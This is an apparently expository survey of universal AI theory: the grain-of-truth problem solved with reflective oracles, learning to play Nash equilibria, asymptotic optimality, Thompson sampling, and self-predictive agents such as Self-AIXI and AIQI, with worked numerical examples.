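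For example, suppose there are only two policies. The first always plays heads and has weight 0.5, and the second tosses a fair coin and has weight 0.3. At the first step, $Q$ outputs heads with probability $0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65$ and tails with probability 0.15, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. If the oracle divides this equally between heads and tails, $\zeta$ gives heads probability 0.75 and tails 0.25.

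After heads, the two policies have weights $0.5/0.75 \approx 0.67$ and $0.15/0.75 = 0.2$. $Q$ then outputs heads with probability about 0.7667 and tails with probability 0.1, and the oracle again assigns the rest. The completed probability of two heads is therefore at least $0.75 \times 0.7667 \approx 0.575$, which matches the $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.25$ given by the original weights. Dividing by $\zeta(h)$ thus prevents the oracle's earlier choices from reducing any policy's share of the probability.

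Each player can now use $\zeta$ as its belief about every other player. The resulting subjective environment is estimable with the oracle, so each player has an optimal policy in the class. Since $\zeta$ dominates every policy in the class, each player's beliefs have a grain of truth.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

Wyeth and colleagues combine this construction with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They assume that the game is repeated forever, each player's reward depends only on the current actions, and all players see all actions and know their own payoffs. Each player believes the others follow $\zeta$, independently of one another, and acts optimally given that belief. Then, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, there is a time after which play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ if it alone changed its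 policy.

The theorem covers only histories that can occur, so players may still be wrong about how others would respond to actions that nobody takes. It also doesn't specify which equilibrium the players approach. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, this can depend on their initial beliefs. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care very little about the future end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

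This last result depends on ties, because an optimal player randomises only at a tie. Once the players have learned enough about each other, the oracle can't avoid ties, though one might expect them to be rare.

Suppose both players care only about the next reward and each assigns probability 0.8 to the other's true policy. Suppose also that player 1's remaining hypotheses about player 2 together predict heads with probability 0.7. If player 2 really plays heads with probability $q$, player 1 expects heads with probability $0.8q + 0.2 \times 0.7$.

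If player 1 were certain to play heads, player 2 would expect heads with probability at least 0.8 and play tails. Player 1 would then expect heads with probability only 0.14 and play tails, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out player 1 being certain to play tails, so player 1's two actions must have equal expected value. This requires $0.8q + 0.14 = 0.5$, so player 2 plays heads with probability $q = 0.45$.

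As in the one-round game, the oracle sets player 2's probability of heads, $q$, so that player 1 is indifferent. If player 1's confidence in the true policy rises to 0.98 and the other hypotheses still predict heads with probability 0.7, $q$ is about 0.496. The players' behaviour therefore approaches a fair coin toss as they learn.

The 2016 paper claimed that convergence in repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, write that the paper neither fully correctly formulated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It built a mixture of environments but did not construct the class of policies or the independent beliefs about each opponent that the theorem requires. The players must all act optimally given their beliefs, but they don't have to know this about each other. The 2016 paper wrongly said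 that every player must know that all the others are Bayesian. The players do have to know the game, and a counterexample in the same paper shows that convergence can fail if they don't.

Convergence also depends on the game never ending. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games. Even in infinite games, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. Levy (2015) examines in *Limits to rational learning* whether play must eventually resemble an exact equilibrium.

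### Nachbar's impossibility result

John Nachbar's papers of 1997 and 2005 seemed to rule out a solution of this kind. As Wyeth and colleagues state the result, no class of policies can satisfy all four of the following conditions in games like repeated Matching Pennies:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
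- **Purity.** Each stochastic policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, in the sense described earlier.
- **Consistency.** The class always contains a nearly optimal response to a player's beliefs.

The result applies if no player has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does, and if knowing the opponent's action in advance is an advantage. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player who commits to one side is guaranteed only 0, while a player who knows the opponent's choice can always win 1.

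To see why the conditions conflict, suppose a class satisfies all of them. By consistency, it contains a nearly optimal policy for player 1. By purity, it also contains a deterministic policy $D_1$ that takes only actions that the first policy takes fairly often. These actions cannot lose much value, or the first policy would not be nearly optimal, so $D_1$ is nearly optimal too.

By caution and symmetry, player 2 can follow the policy that always plays the opposite of $D_1$'s action. Player 1 then loses every round. By learnability, player 1 learns to predict player 2's next action with near certainty and could win the next round by switching actions, so $D_1$ is not nearly optimal after all.

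The oracle-computable policies satisfy learnability because $\zeta$ is a dominant mixture, and consistency because they include exactly optimal responses. They also satisfy caution and symmetry, since any computable change to an oracle-computable policy gives another oracle-computable policy. The earlier policy that disagrees with every deterministic program shows that they fail purity. Player 2 can still query the oracle about player 1 and play the opposite of the predicted action, but this wins only half the time when player 1 tosses a fair coin.

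Nachbar's argument also strengthens the earlier result about deterministic optimal policies, because it replaces an environment designed to defeat deterministic programs with repeated Matching Pennies and a dominant belief. Suppose player 1 discounts geometrically and believes its opponent follows $\zeta$. If some deterministic oracle-computable policy were optimal for player 1, the opponent policy that always plays the opposite of player 1's move would be oracle-computable too, and player 1 would learn to predict it while continuing to lose. So no deterministic oracle-computable policy can be optimal for player 1, however patient it is.

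### Randomly perturbed payoffs

Foster and Young make a different objection. They consider Matching Pennies with prizes such as ice cream, a milk shake and a bag of chips, where neither player knows how much the other values each prize. They model this by changing each payoff by a small random amount once, before play begins. These amounts come from a continuous distribution on an interval of width $\lambda$, and each player sees only its own payoffs.

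A player's predictions can depend on what both players have done so far but not on payoffs, because the opponent's behaviour cannot depend on payoffs that the opponent doesn't know. There are only countably many finite histories, so the player can make only countably many predictions.

Suppose the players care only about the next reward. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if its prediction makes heads and tails exactly equal in expected value. If it predicts heads with probability 0.127, for example, its payoffs must satisfy an exact equation. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy that equation with probability 0. Because there are only countably many possible predictions, the probability that the payoffs satisfy the equation for any of them is also 0. With probability 1, therefore, both players play a definite action at every step, but one of them would switch if both predicted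 these actions accurately.

The proof is harder for patient players because they might be indifferent between long plans. Foster and Young first show that good predictions would force both players to randomise for many consecutive steps. A player who does this must be exactly indifferent between playing heads at every one of those steps and playing tails at every one. Over enough steps, the difference in expected payoff between these two plans always increases with one combination of the player's own payoffs. It is therefore zero for at most one value of that combination, which again has probability 0.

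Foster and Young conclude that, if $\lambda$ is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers any way of learning from observed actions and all finite two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. An outside observer might still see average frequencies that look like an equilibrium, even though the players cannot predict each other.

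Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why this does not contradict their convergence result. The class of oracle-computable policies is countable, so arbitrary real numbers cannot occur as payoffs. The oracle also controls the mixture enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal, through the way it completes programs that may not halt.

The first point is correct, but it restricts the convergence theorem, and Foster and Young's theorem still holds. A given reflective oracle makes only countably many numbers estimable, so payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never among them. If both players' policies were in the class, $\zeta$ would learn to predict them. Foster and Young's theorem therefore implies that, with probability 1, at least one optimal player with such payoffs follows a policy outside the class.

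Choosing the oracle after the payoffs would let programs use it to estimate the payoffs, but it would violate Foster and Young's assumptions. The players' beliefs come from the oracle, so their predictions would depend on payoffs that should be private.

The second point needs qualifying, because $\zeta$ makes only one prediction after each history. If that prediction is ½, a player whose payoffs make it indifferent at ½ can randomise, but a player indifferent at 0.501 cannot. The oracle therefore cannot create a tie for all possible payoffs at once.

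Players can still learn when payoffs are computable, because different payoffs lead to different histories. Each possible policy has a positive weight, and as the true policies become clear from the history, the oracle can create ties for the players actually present. The beliefs do not have to depend on the payoffs in advance. But a tie could occur at only countably many histories, which is enough to cover all computable payoffs but leaves out almost all real-valued ones.

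The error bound can also grow as payoffs become more precise. If a policy's weight is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program, then adding $k$ random binary digits to a player's payoffs can reduce the weight by a factor of about $2^k$. This raises the bound on the total squared error by about $0.35k$, or about 17 for 50 digits. The bound is finite for any finite number of digits but grows without limit as we add more, and payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution have infinitely many digits.

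Foster and Young's result also depends on exact optimality, since a player who accepts a small loss can randomise without being exactly indifferent. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies such players, who play $\varepsilon$-best responses, regularly test their hypotheses about each other against recent actions, and replace the hypotheses that fail. In Foster and Young's version of Matching Pennies, where a win is worth about 1 and a loss about −1, both players could toss fair coins forever. Each would then lose at most $\lambda/2$ per round compared with its best response, or 0.005 when $\lambda = 0.01$, and could predict the other's action probabilities exactly.

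## Can an agent that does not know its environment learn to act optimally?

An agent can learn to act optimally in the long run, but always taking the action it believes is best does not guarantee this. If it wrongly believes an action is dangerous, it may never try that action and so never discover the mistake. Agents can avoid this problem by exploring at random. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, which is oracle-computable with a suitable prior. Agents that use it approach a Nash equilibrium even in games whose rules they do not know, but they may do themselves permanent damage while exploring.

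### Two standards of optimality

A *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest expected reward according to the agent's prior, so it is an optimal policy for the agent's mixture of environments. AIXI and reflective AIXI are Bayes-optimal. *Asymptotic optimality* instead compares the agent with one that knows the true environment $\mu$. At step $t$, the agent's shortfall is

$$d_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}),$$

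where $h_{<t}$ is the history that its own policy $\pi$ has produced. The shortfall must tend to zero in every environment of a given class, in one of three senses:

| Form | Requirement | Large shortfalls that it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, $d_t \to 0$ | Finitely many |
| In mean | The expected value of $d_t$ tends to 0 | Infinitely many, if their probability tends to 0 |
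| Weak | With probability 1, the average of $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ tends to 0 | Infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |

The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that always has a large shortfall at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no shortfall at other steps, can be weakly optimal but is not optimal in mean. Suppose instead that for each $n$, independently and with probability $1/n$, an agent does badly from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$. Its expected shortfall tends to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But with probability 1 it has infinitely many bad periods, each as long as all the time before it, so its average shortfall does not tend to zero and it is not weakly optimal.

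### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may never explore

Suppose an agent can wait, for a reward of 0.5 at each step, or open a door that it can never close. The door leads to either a treasure, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or a trap, which gives 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.6 to the trap. Opening the door therefore has an expected reward of 0.4 per step, compared with 0.5 for waiting, so the agent waits.

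Waiting gives the same reward whether or not there is a treasure, so the agent learns nothing and faces the same choice at the next step. If there is a treasure, the agent's shortfall stays at 0.5 forever. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as an agent that stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. This agent never explores, even though it gives the treasure a probability of 40 per cent.

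Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments.

A bad prior can make the problem extreme. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a *dogmatic* prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy $\pi$. The construction starts from a universal mixture $\xi$ and adds a "hell" environment, which behaves like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Suppose hell gets 100 times the weight of $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at 100 to 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most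 $1/101$, and the agent keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

The dogmatic prior still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. This guarantees that the agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not the results of actions it avoids.

Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference* prior for agents with a fixed finite lifetime. It comes from a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before the environment receives them. The environment receives random actions whatever the agent does, so all actions have equal expected value at every step. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

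*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows how dogmatic priors can prevent learning in an unknown game. Two players play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three and player 2 wins one in three. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each believes that deviating from its own pattern would lead to a reward of 0 forever. Both are Bayes-optimal, yet they never approach an equilibrium. In a known repeated game, players could not hold such beliefs because they would know the reward for each combination of actions.

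### What deterministic agents cannot learn

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied the class of all deterministic computable environments with finitely many actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that if the discount weights are computable and their remaining sum $\Gamma_t$ is always positive, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

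To see why, suppose that discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$, and that *up* always gives a reward of 0.5 and *down* gives 0. A policy that is about to play *down* three times in a row has a value of at most $0.9^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.36$, while the optimal value is 0.5. There is therefore some step $T$ after which a strongly optimal policy never starts such a run.

In a modified environment, three *downs* in a row, starting after step $T$, unlock a reward of 1 for every later *down*. The policy receives the same rewards as before, so it cannot detect the change. Its value after $T$ is at most 0.5, while always playing *down* is worth at least $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The policy is therefore not strongly optimal in the new environment. This environment is computable because its program needs to store only the number $T$. For other discount functions, the run of *downs* must be long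 enough to account for a fixed share of the remaining discount weight.

Whether a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal with the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. These weights give $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, so half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. The agent may have to explore from step $t$ to step $2t$ to find a hidden reward, and if it does this infinitely often, it keeps spending a fixed share of its time exploring.

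With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter describe a policy that usually acts optimally for the first listed environment consistent with the history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of about $\ln n$ random actions. It explores for only about 100 of its first million steps, but the bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. This policy is weakly optimal with probability 1. Replacing its random choices with a suitable fixed sequence makes it deterministic, but that sequence is uncomputable.

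### Exploring with a vanishing probability

A stochastic agent can keep exploring forever while the probability that it explores at any given step tends to zero. Suppose the agent in the *up* and *down* example plays *down* with probability $1/\ln t$ at each later step $t$, independently of its earlier choices. Its shortfall in the original environment tends to zero, even in the middle of a run of *downs*, because it will probably play *up* next. But the probabilities of three *downs* in a row, roughly $1/(\ln t)^3$, have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 the agent plays such runs infinitely often and discovers the hidden reward.

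Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this advantage in an agent called Inq. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number of steps $m$ such that $\Gamma_{t+m}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon$ for all $t$. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ do not.

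Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. For each length $m$, it also considers the $m$-step plan from which it expects to learn most about its environment. The more it expects to learn from a plan, the more likely it is to take the plan's next action, and it decides again at every step whether to continue. Its prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. As it does, Inq becomes able to accurately predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

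No ordinary program can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even if it uses randomness. A computable environment could estimate the program's action probabilities to within 0.1 and reward only the action with the lower estimate. The program would earn at most 0.6 per step on average, while an agent that repeated the environment's calculation could earn 1. This permanent shortfall of at least 0.4 rules out all three forms of asymptotic optimality.

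### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, explores by acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use the following version:

1. Sample an environment $\rho$ from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the history.
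2. Follow an optimal policy for $\rho$ for one *effective horizon*, which is the number of steps until only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the current discount weight remains.
3. Update the posterior and return to the first step.

The fractions $\varepsilon_t$ tend to zero over time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, the agent follows each sampled policy for 44 steps.

In the door example, the agent samples the treasure with probability 0.4 and then opens the door. If it samples the trap, it waits for one effective horizon and samples again. The agent opens the door by the fifth sample with probability $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$, and eventually with probability 1.

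Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, if the prior gives each of them a positive weight. The proof works for any discount weights with a finite sum. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment $\mu$ does not tend to zero. The agent also learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, which includes a chance of following the optimal policy of any environment that keeps a substantial weight. So for large $t$, with high probability, the sampled environment $\rho$ and the true environment $\mu$ nearly agree about the values of both of their optimal policies. This gives

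$$V^{*}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\rho} \leq V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\rho} \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\mu},$$

so the policy that is optimal for $\rho$ is also nearly optimal for $\mu$.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to a sampled policy for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of ½, but the agent keeps sampling environments where a two-step detour has recently started to give more. After the first step of the detour, turning back would be better, but the agent takes the second step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, although it becomes less likely at any given time. Inq avoids the problem by choosing again at each step.

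Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues prove only that it is asymptotically optimal in mean and leave open whether it is weakly so. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, approximate versions of Inq and the Thompson sampling agent did about equally well at finding a reward on a 10 by 10 grid, but Inq did better on a 20 by 20 grid. This is probably because the Thompson sampling agent could plan only six steps ahead, so it moved at random whenever it sampled an environment with a more distant reward.

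### What exploration can cost

An agent can be asymptotically optimal without avoiding traps. If the agent opens the door and finds the trap, every policy is worth 0 from then on, so the agent has no shortfall and counts as optimal. Yet by its own prior, opening the door was worth only 0.4 and waiting was worth 0.5. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent (2020)* argues that such dangers can make it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring.

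Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even without traps. In a variant of an example by Leike and colleagues, one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 other levers always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe lever, because one failed attempt would lose more reward than finding the best lever could gain. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one.

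Leike and colleagues also study *regret*, the expected undiscounted reward that an agent loses over its first $m$ steps compared with the best policy for those steps. Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the discount weights are positive and decreasing, the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$, and the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that the lasting loss from early mistakes tends to zero. Without recoverability, no agent can guarantee low regret. In the door example, an agent loses heavily if it opens the door to a trap or never opens the door to a treasure.

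### Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling over the reflective class is oracle-computable if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can estimate both the weights and $\Gamma_t$. Giving the $i$th program weight $1/(i(i+1))$ satisfies the conditions on the weights. With the oracle, a program can estimate the probability that each environment assigns to the history, and so the posterior weights. It can then sample an environment with exactly its posterior probability and query the oracle to follow that environment's optimal policy. The horizon does not have to be exact, as long as the fraction of discount weight beyond it tends to zero.

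A policy's only input is the history, which does not include the environment the agent last sampled. The program therefore computes the probability that the agent sampled each environment from the actions taken since the last sampling. Suppose the agent was equally likely to sample an environment whose optimal policy always takes $A$ or one whose optimal policy tosses a fair coin. If the agent then took $A$, the probability that it sampled the first environment is $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$, and the policy takes $A$ next with probability $2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6$.

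The proof fails for weights based on program length, because they sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.8, then with probability 0.2 the first attempt to sample an environment runs forever and the agent never acts. Reflective AIXI needs only a dominant mixture, which the oracle can complete, but Thompson sampling needs the weight of each environment. Wyeth and colleagues point out that completing the mixture does not supply these weights, and that weights completed one by one might not sum to 1. Dividing by the total does not work either, because the resulting weights are no longer lower semicomputable.

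### Convergence in unknown games

If all the players use oracle-computable policies, each player's subjective environment belongs to the reflective class, so Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in that environment. This means that its expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero. Since the shortfall is never negative, the probability that it exceeds any fixed $\varepsilon$ also tends to zero.

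With a limit-computable reflective oracle, this gives the main theorem of Wyeth and colleagues. There are limit-computable policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ such that in every computable game with $n$ players, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every player $i$, the probability that $\pi_i$ is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. An $\varepsilon$-best response has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best available against the other players' actual policies. Since there are finitely many players, the probability that they all play $\varepsilon$-best responses at once, and so form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, also tends to 1.

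The same policies work in every such game. The game does not have to repeat, and the players do not need to know its rules or how many other players there are. The guarantee is weaker in one respect than the guarantee for Bayes-optimal players in known repeated games, because it allows lapses to continue forever if they become increasingly unlikely. Like that guarantee, it covers only histories that can occur. If the players have already done irreversible damage, they may converge to an equilibrium in which everyone does badly.

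Thompson sampling randomises to explore, while the oracle's random answers let an agent choose between tied actions. Neither environment in the door example contains a tie, but the agent still has to choose at random which one to act on. An agent may need both kinds of randomness, because if it samples the diagonal environment described earlier and $\gamma$ is below ½, the oracle-computable optimal policy it then follows must itself be stochastic.

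## Can an agent predict its own policy and still act optimally?

An agent that can predict its own future actions does not have to plan them. It can estimate how much reward would follow each available action if it then acted as predicted, and take the action with the highest estimate. A reflective oracle lets such an agent include its own policy among the policies it considers possible. The agent can still be suboptimal, because it may be wrong about what it would do after an action it never takes. Taking occasional random actions corrects this mistake but causes a small permanent loss of reward.

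### Predicting instead of planning

AIXI chooses each action by working through every possible future, and repeats the process after each new percept. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) calls this wasteful. Programs such as MuZero, which learns to play board games, save computation by training a model to predict the moves their own search will select. The paper extends this idea to an agent called Self-AIXI, which does almost no planning.

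Self-AIXI uses two mixtures. The environment mixture $\xi$ predicts percepts, as in AIXI. The *self-model* $\zeta$ is a mixture of policies, and it predicts the agent's next actions from its past ones. At each history $h$, the agent chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha),$$

where $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and letting $\zeta$ choose every later action. AIXI alternates between maxima and averages without end, whereas this calculation has one maximum, over the current action, and only averages after it.

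Each choice is at least as good as what the self-model predicted the agent would do. The choice then becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns to predict such improvements, and later estimates take them into account. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

### Putting the agent in its own class

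Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the policy class used to define $\zeta$ includes $\pi_S$, so that the self-model learns to predict the agent. They leave constructing such a class to future work. Constructing it is the grain of truth problem for a single agent, since adding $\pi_S$ to a class changes $\zeta$ and so can change $\pi_S$.

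Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with the class of oracle-computable policies. This class has a dominant mixture $\zeta$ whose probabilities a program can estimate with the oracle. If a program can also estimate the probabilities of $\xi$ this way, it can estimate $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$ for each action. The agent then compares two actions with one oracle query, as before, but the comparison program uses these values instead of the optimal ones. The resulting policy may be stochastic, but it is oracle-computable, so $\zeta$ gives it a positive weight.

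This works when an ordinary program can estimate $\xi$. With a typed oracle, it also works when $\xi$ is a dominant mixture of the reflective class.

### A mistake that the agent never discovers

An agent can predict its own actions correctly on the path it follows and still act suboptimally. The earlier two-step game with the coloured light shows this if one reward is changed. Going *left* first gives a reward of 0.5, and the better second action then gives 0.3. Going *right* first gives no reward and shows a light. The correct response then gives 1.0 if the light is green and 0.8 if it is red, while the wrong response gives 0 or 0.2.

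If the agent knows these rules and plays the game repeatedly with $\gamma = 0.9$, always going right and responding correctly has value 0.426, while always going left has value 0.405.

Let the self-model be a mixture of only two policies. The first has weight 0.99, always goes left, and takes the better second action in every situation. The second has weight 0.01 and tosses a fair coin for every action. Self-AIXI evaluates its first move as follows:

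- If it goes left, it will almost certainly continue with the first policy, so left is worth about 0.405.
- If it goes right, it cannot be following the first policy, which never goes right. Only the coin-tossing policy is left, so the self-model predicts random actions from then on, and right is worth about 0.286.

The agent therefore goes left in every game. It behaves exactly like the first policy, so its self-model predicts its behaviour almost perfectly, yet the agent loses about 0.02 forever. It would respond correctly to the light if it went right, but it never finds this out.

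The example depends on a correction by Wyeth and colleagues. One formula in the 2023 paper averages over policies without first accounting for the action being evaluated. With that formula, the agent would remain 99 per cent confident in the first policy when evaluating right. It would value right at 0.408 and left at 0.404, and go right. Wyeth and colleagues describe this version as a kind of causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. They think Catt and colleagues probably did not intend it, because it conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper. The corrected version follows evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action reveals. In this example, going right would reveal that the agent is a coin-tosser.

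The second assumption of Catt and colleagues rules out such cases. They call a policy *sensible off-policy* if, from some time on, its expected shortfall from the optimum one step later is at most $c$ times as large after the worst next action as after the policy's own next action, for some fixed $c < 1/\gamma$. Their proof applies this comparison to the self-model, whose shortfall in the example is much larger after going right than after going left. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and say that nobody has proved it for any combination of policy and environment classes. Their oracle construction does not supply a proof either.

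### Random exploration replaces the assumption

Kim and Lee avoid this condition by having Self-AIXI choose an action uniformly at random with a small fixed probability $\tau$ and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the agent now sometimes goes right, so going right no longer rules out its own policy. If its self-model includes the new policy, the agent learns that it usually responds correctly to the light, and its estimate for going right becomes accurate.

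The proof starts from the fact that the agent takes any particular sequence of $m$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^m$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. So as its predictions about its actual future improve, its predictions about what follows each such sequence must improve too. The agent then nearly always takes the best action given its own later behaviour, even along the path that an optimal policy would follow. Adding up the small losses along that path shows that its whole policy is nearly optimal.

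The remaining shortfall is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.0005$. The theorem still requires the agent's policy to be in its own class, which a reflective oracle makes possible. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent avoids traps, because an agent that explores at a fixed rate will eventually enter any trap it can reach.

Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment either. It predicts its own discounted reward over the next $H$ steps from the history and the current action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The correct value of a prediction becomes known only $H$ steps later, so AIQI rotates through $N$ predictors, with $N$ at least $H$. This way, the result of each predictor's last prediction is known before its next turn.

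For every $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays within $\varepsilon$, apart from an arbitrarily small excess. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIQI can do this by exploring with probability 0.001, looking 66 steps ahead, rounding rewards to multiples of 0.001 and rotating 104 predictors. For any $\varepsilon$ below ¼, no deterministic policy can achieve this in all computable deterministic environments.

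AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because its rewards depend on its own later actions. The class of all predictors that a program can estimate with a reflective oracle provides one, as long as AIQI can break ties at random. If every player in a game is such an agent, with probability 1 they all eventually play $\varepsilon$-best responses. This is stronger than the guarantee for Thompson sampling, which allows deviations from these responses that become ever rarer.

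However, AIQI has to learn from its own behaviour. If another policy produced the history, AIQI learns how much reward that policy would collect after each action. Kim and Lee construct a case where AIQI fails to become even nearly optimal for this reason, although some policy could learn to act optimally from the same history. AIXI learns to act optimally whenever some policy can.

### One predictor for actions and percepts

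Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. It updates its self-model only on its actions and its environment mixture only on percepts. Other agents use a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so their own actions can also be evidence about the environment.

Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* plans with an ordinary universal mixture over such sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the agent's own behaviour then lies outside its hypothesis class, and that the agent fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences. Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI*, from July 2025, uses a reflective oracle so that the class can include the agent.

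*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a general theory of such agents. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which gives the probabilities of the agent's actions as well as its percepts. A mixture $\rho$ of universes provides a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid ha)$. The agent can follow an *embedded best response*, which is an optimal policy for $\rho(e \mid ha)$. Alternatively, it can plan only one step ahead and use its self-model to predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI does.

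In both cases, $\rho$ needs a grain of truth, so the class must contain universes in which agents use $\rho$ itself. The paper shows how to achieve this with reflective oracles. It also proves the existence of an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a universal predictor for a class of programs that may use the predictor.

An embedded best response can differ from an ordinary best response. Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each of them 2 and mutual defection pays each of them 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player believes with probability $P$ that its opponent is an exact copy of itself and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent is unrelated and cooperates with probability $c$. The two actions are then worth

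$$\text{cooperate: } 2P + 2(1-P)c, \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-P)c .$$

The difference is $2P - 1$, so the player should cooperate if the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. An ordinary best response holds the opponent's policy fixed, and defecting is then always better by 1.

The paper studies two such agents that play repeatedly, care only about the next reward and follow the same deterministic policy without knowing it. Let $\alpha$ be each agent's prior probability that its opponent is a copy, and let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. Two copies both defect for $k$ rounds with probability $m_k$, but for two unrelated players the probability is only $m_k^2$. A long record of mutual defection is therefore evidence that the opponent is a copy. With $\alpha = 0.2$, both players defect until $m_k$ falls below ¼, then cooperate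 forever. If $m_k$ never falls that low, they defect forever.

A prior that favours short programs can make $\alpha$ large, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

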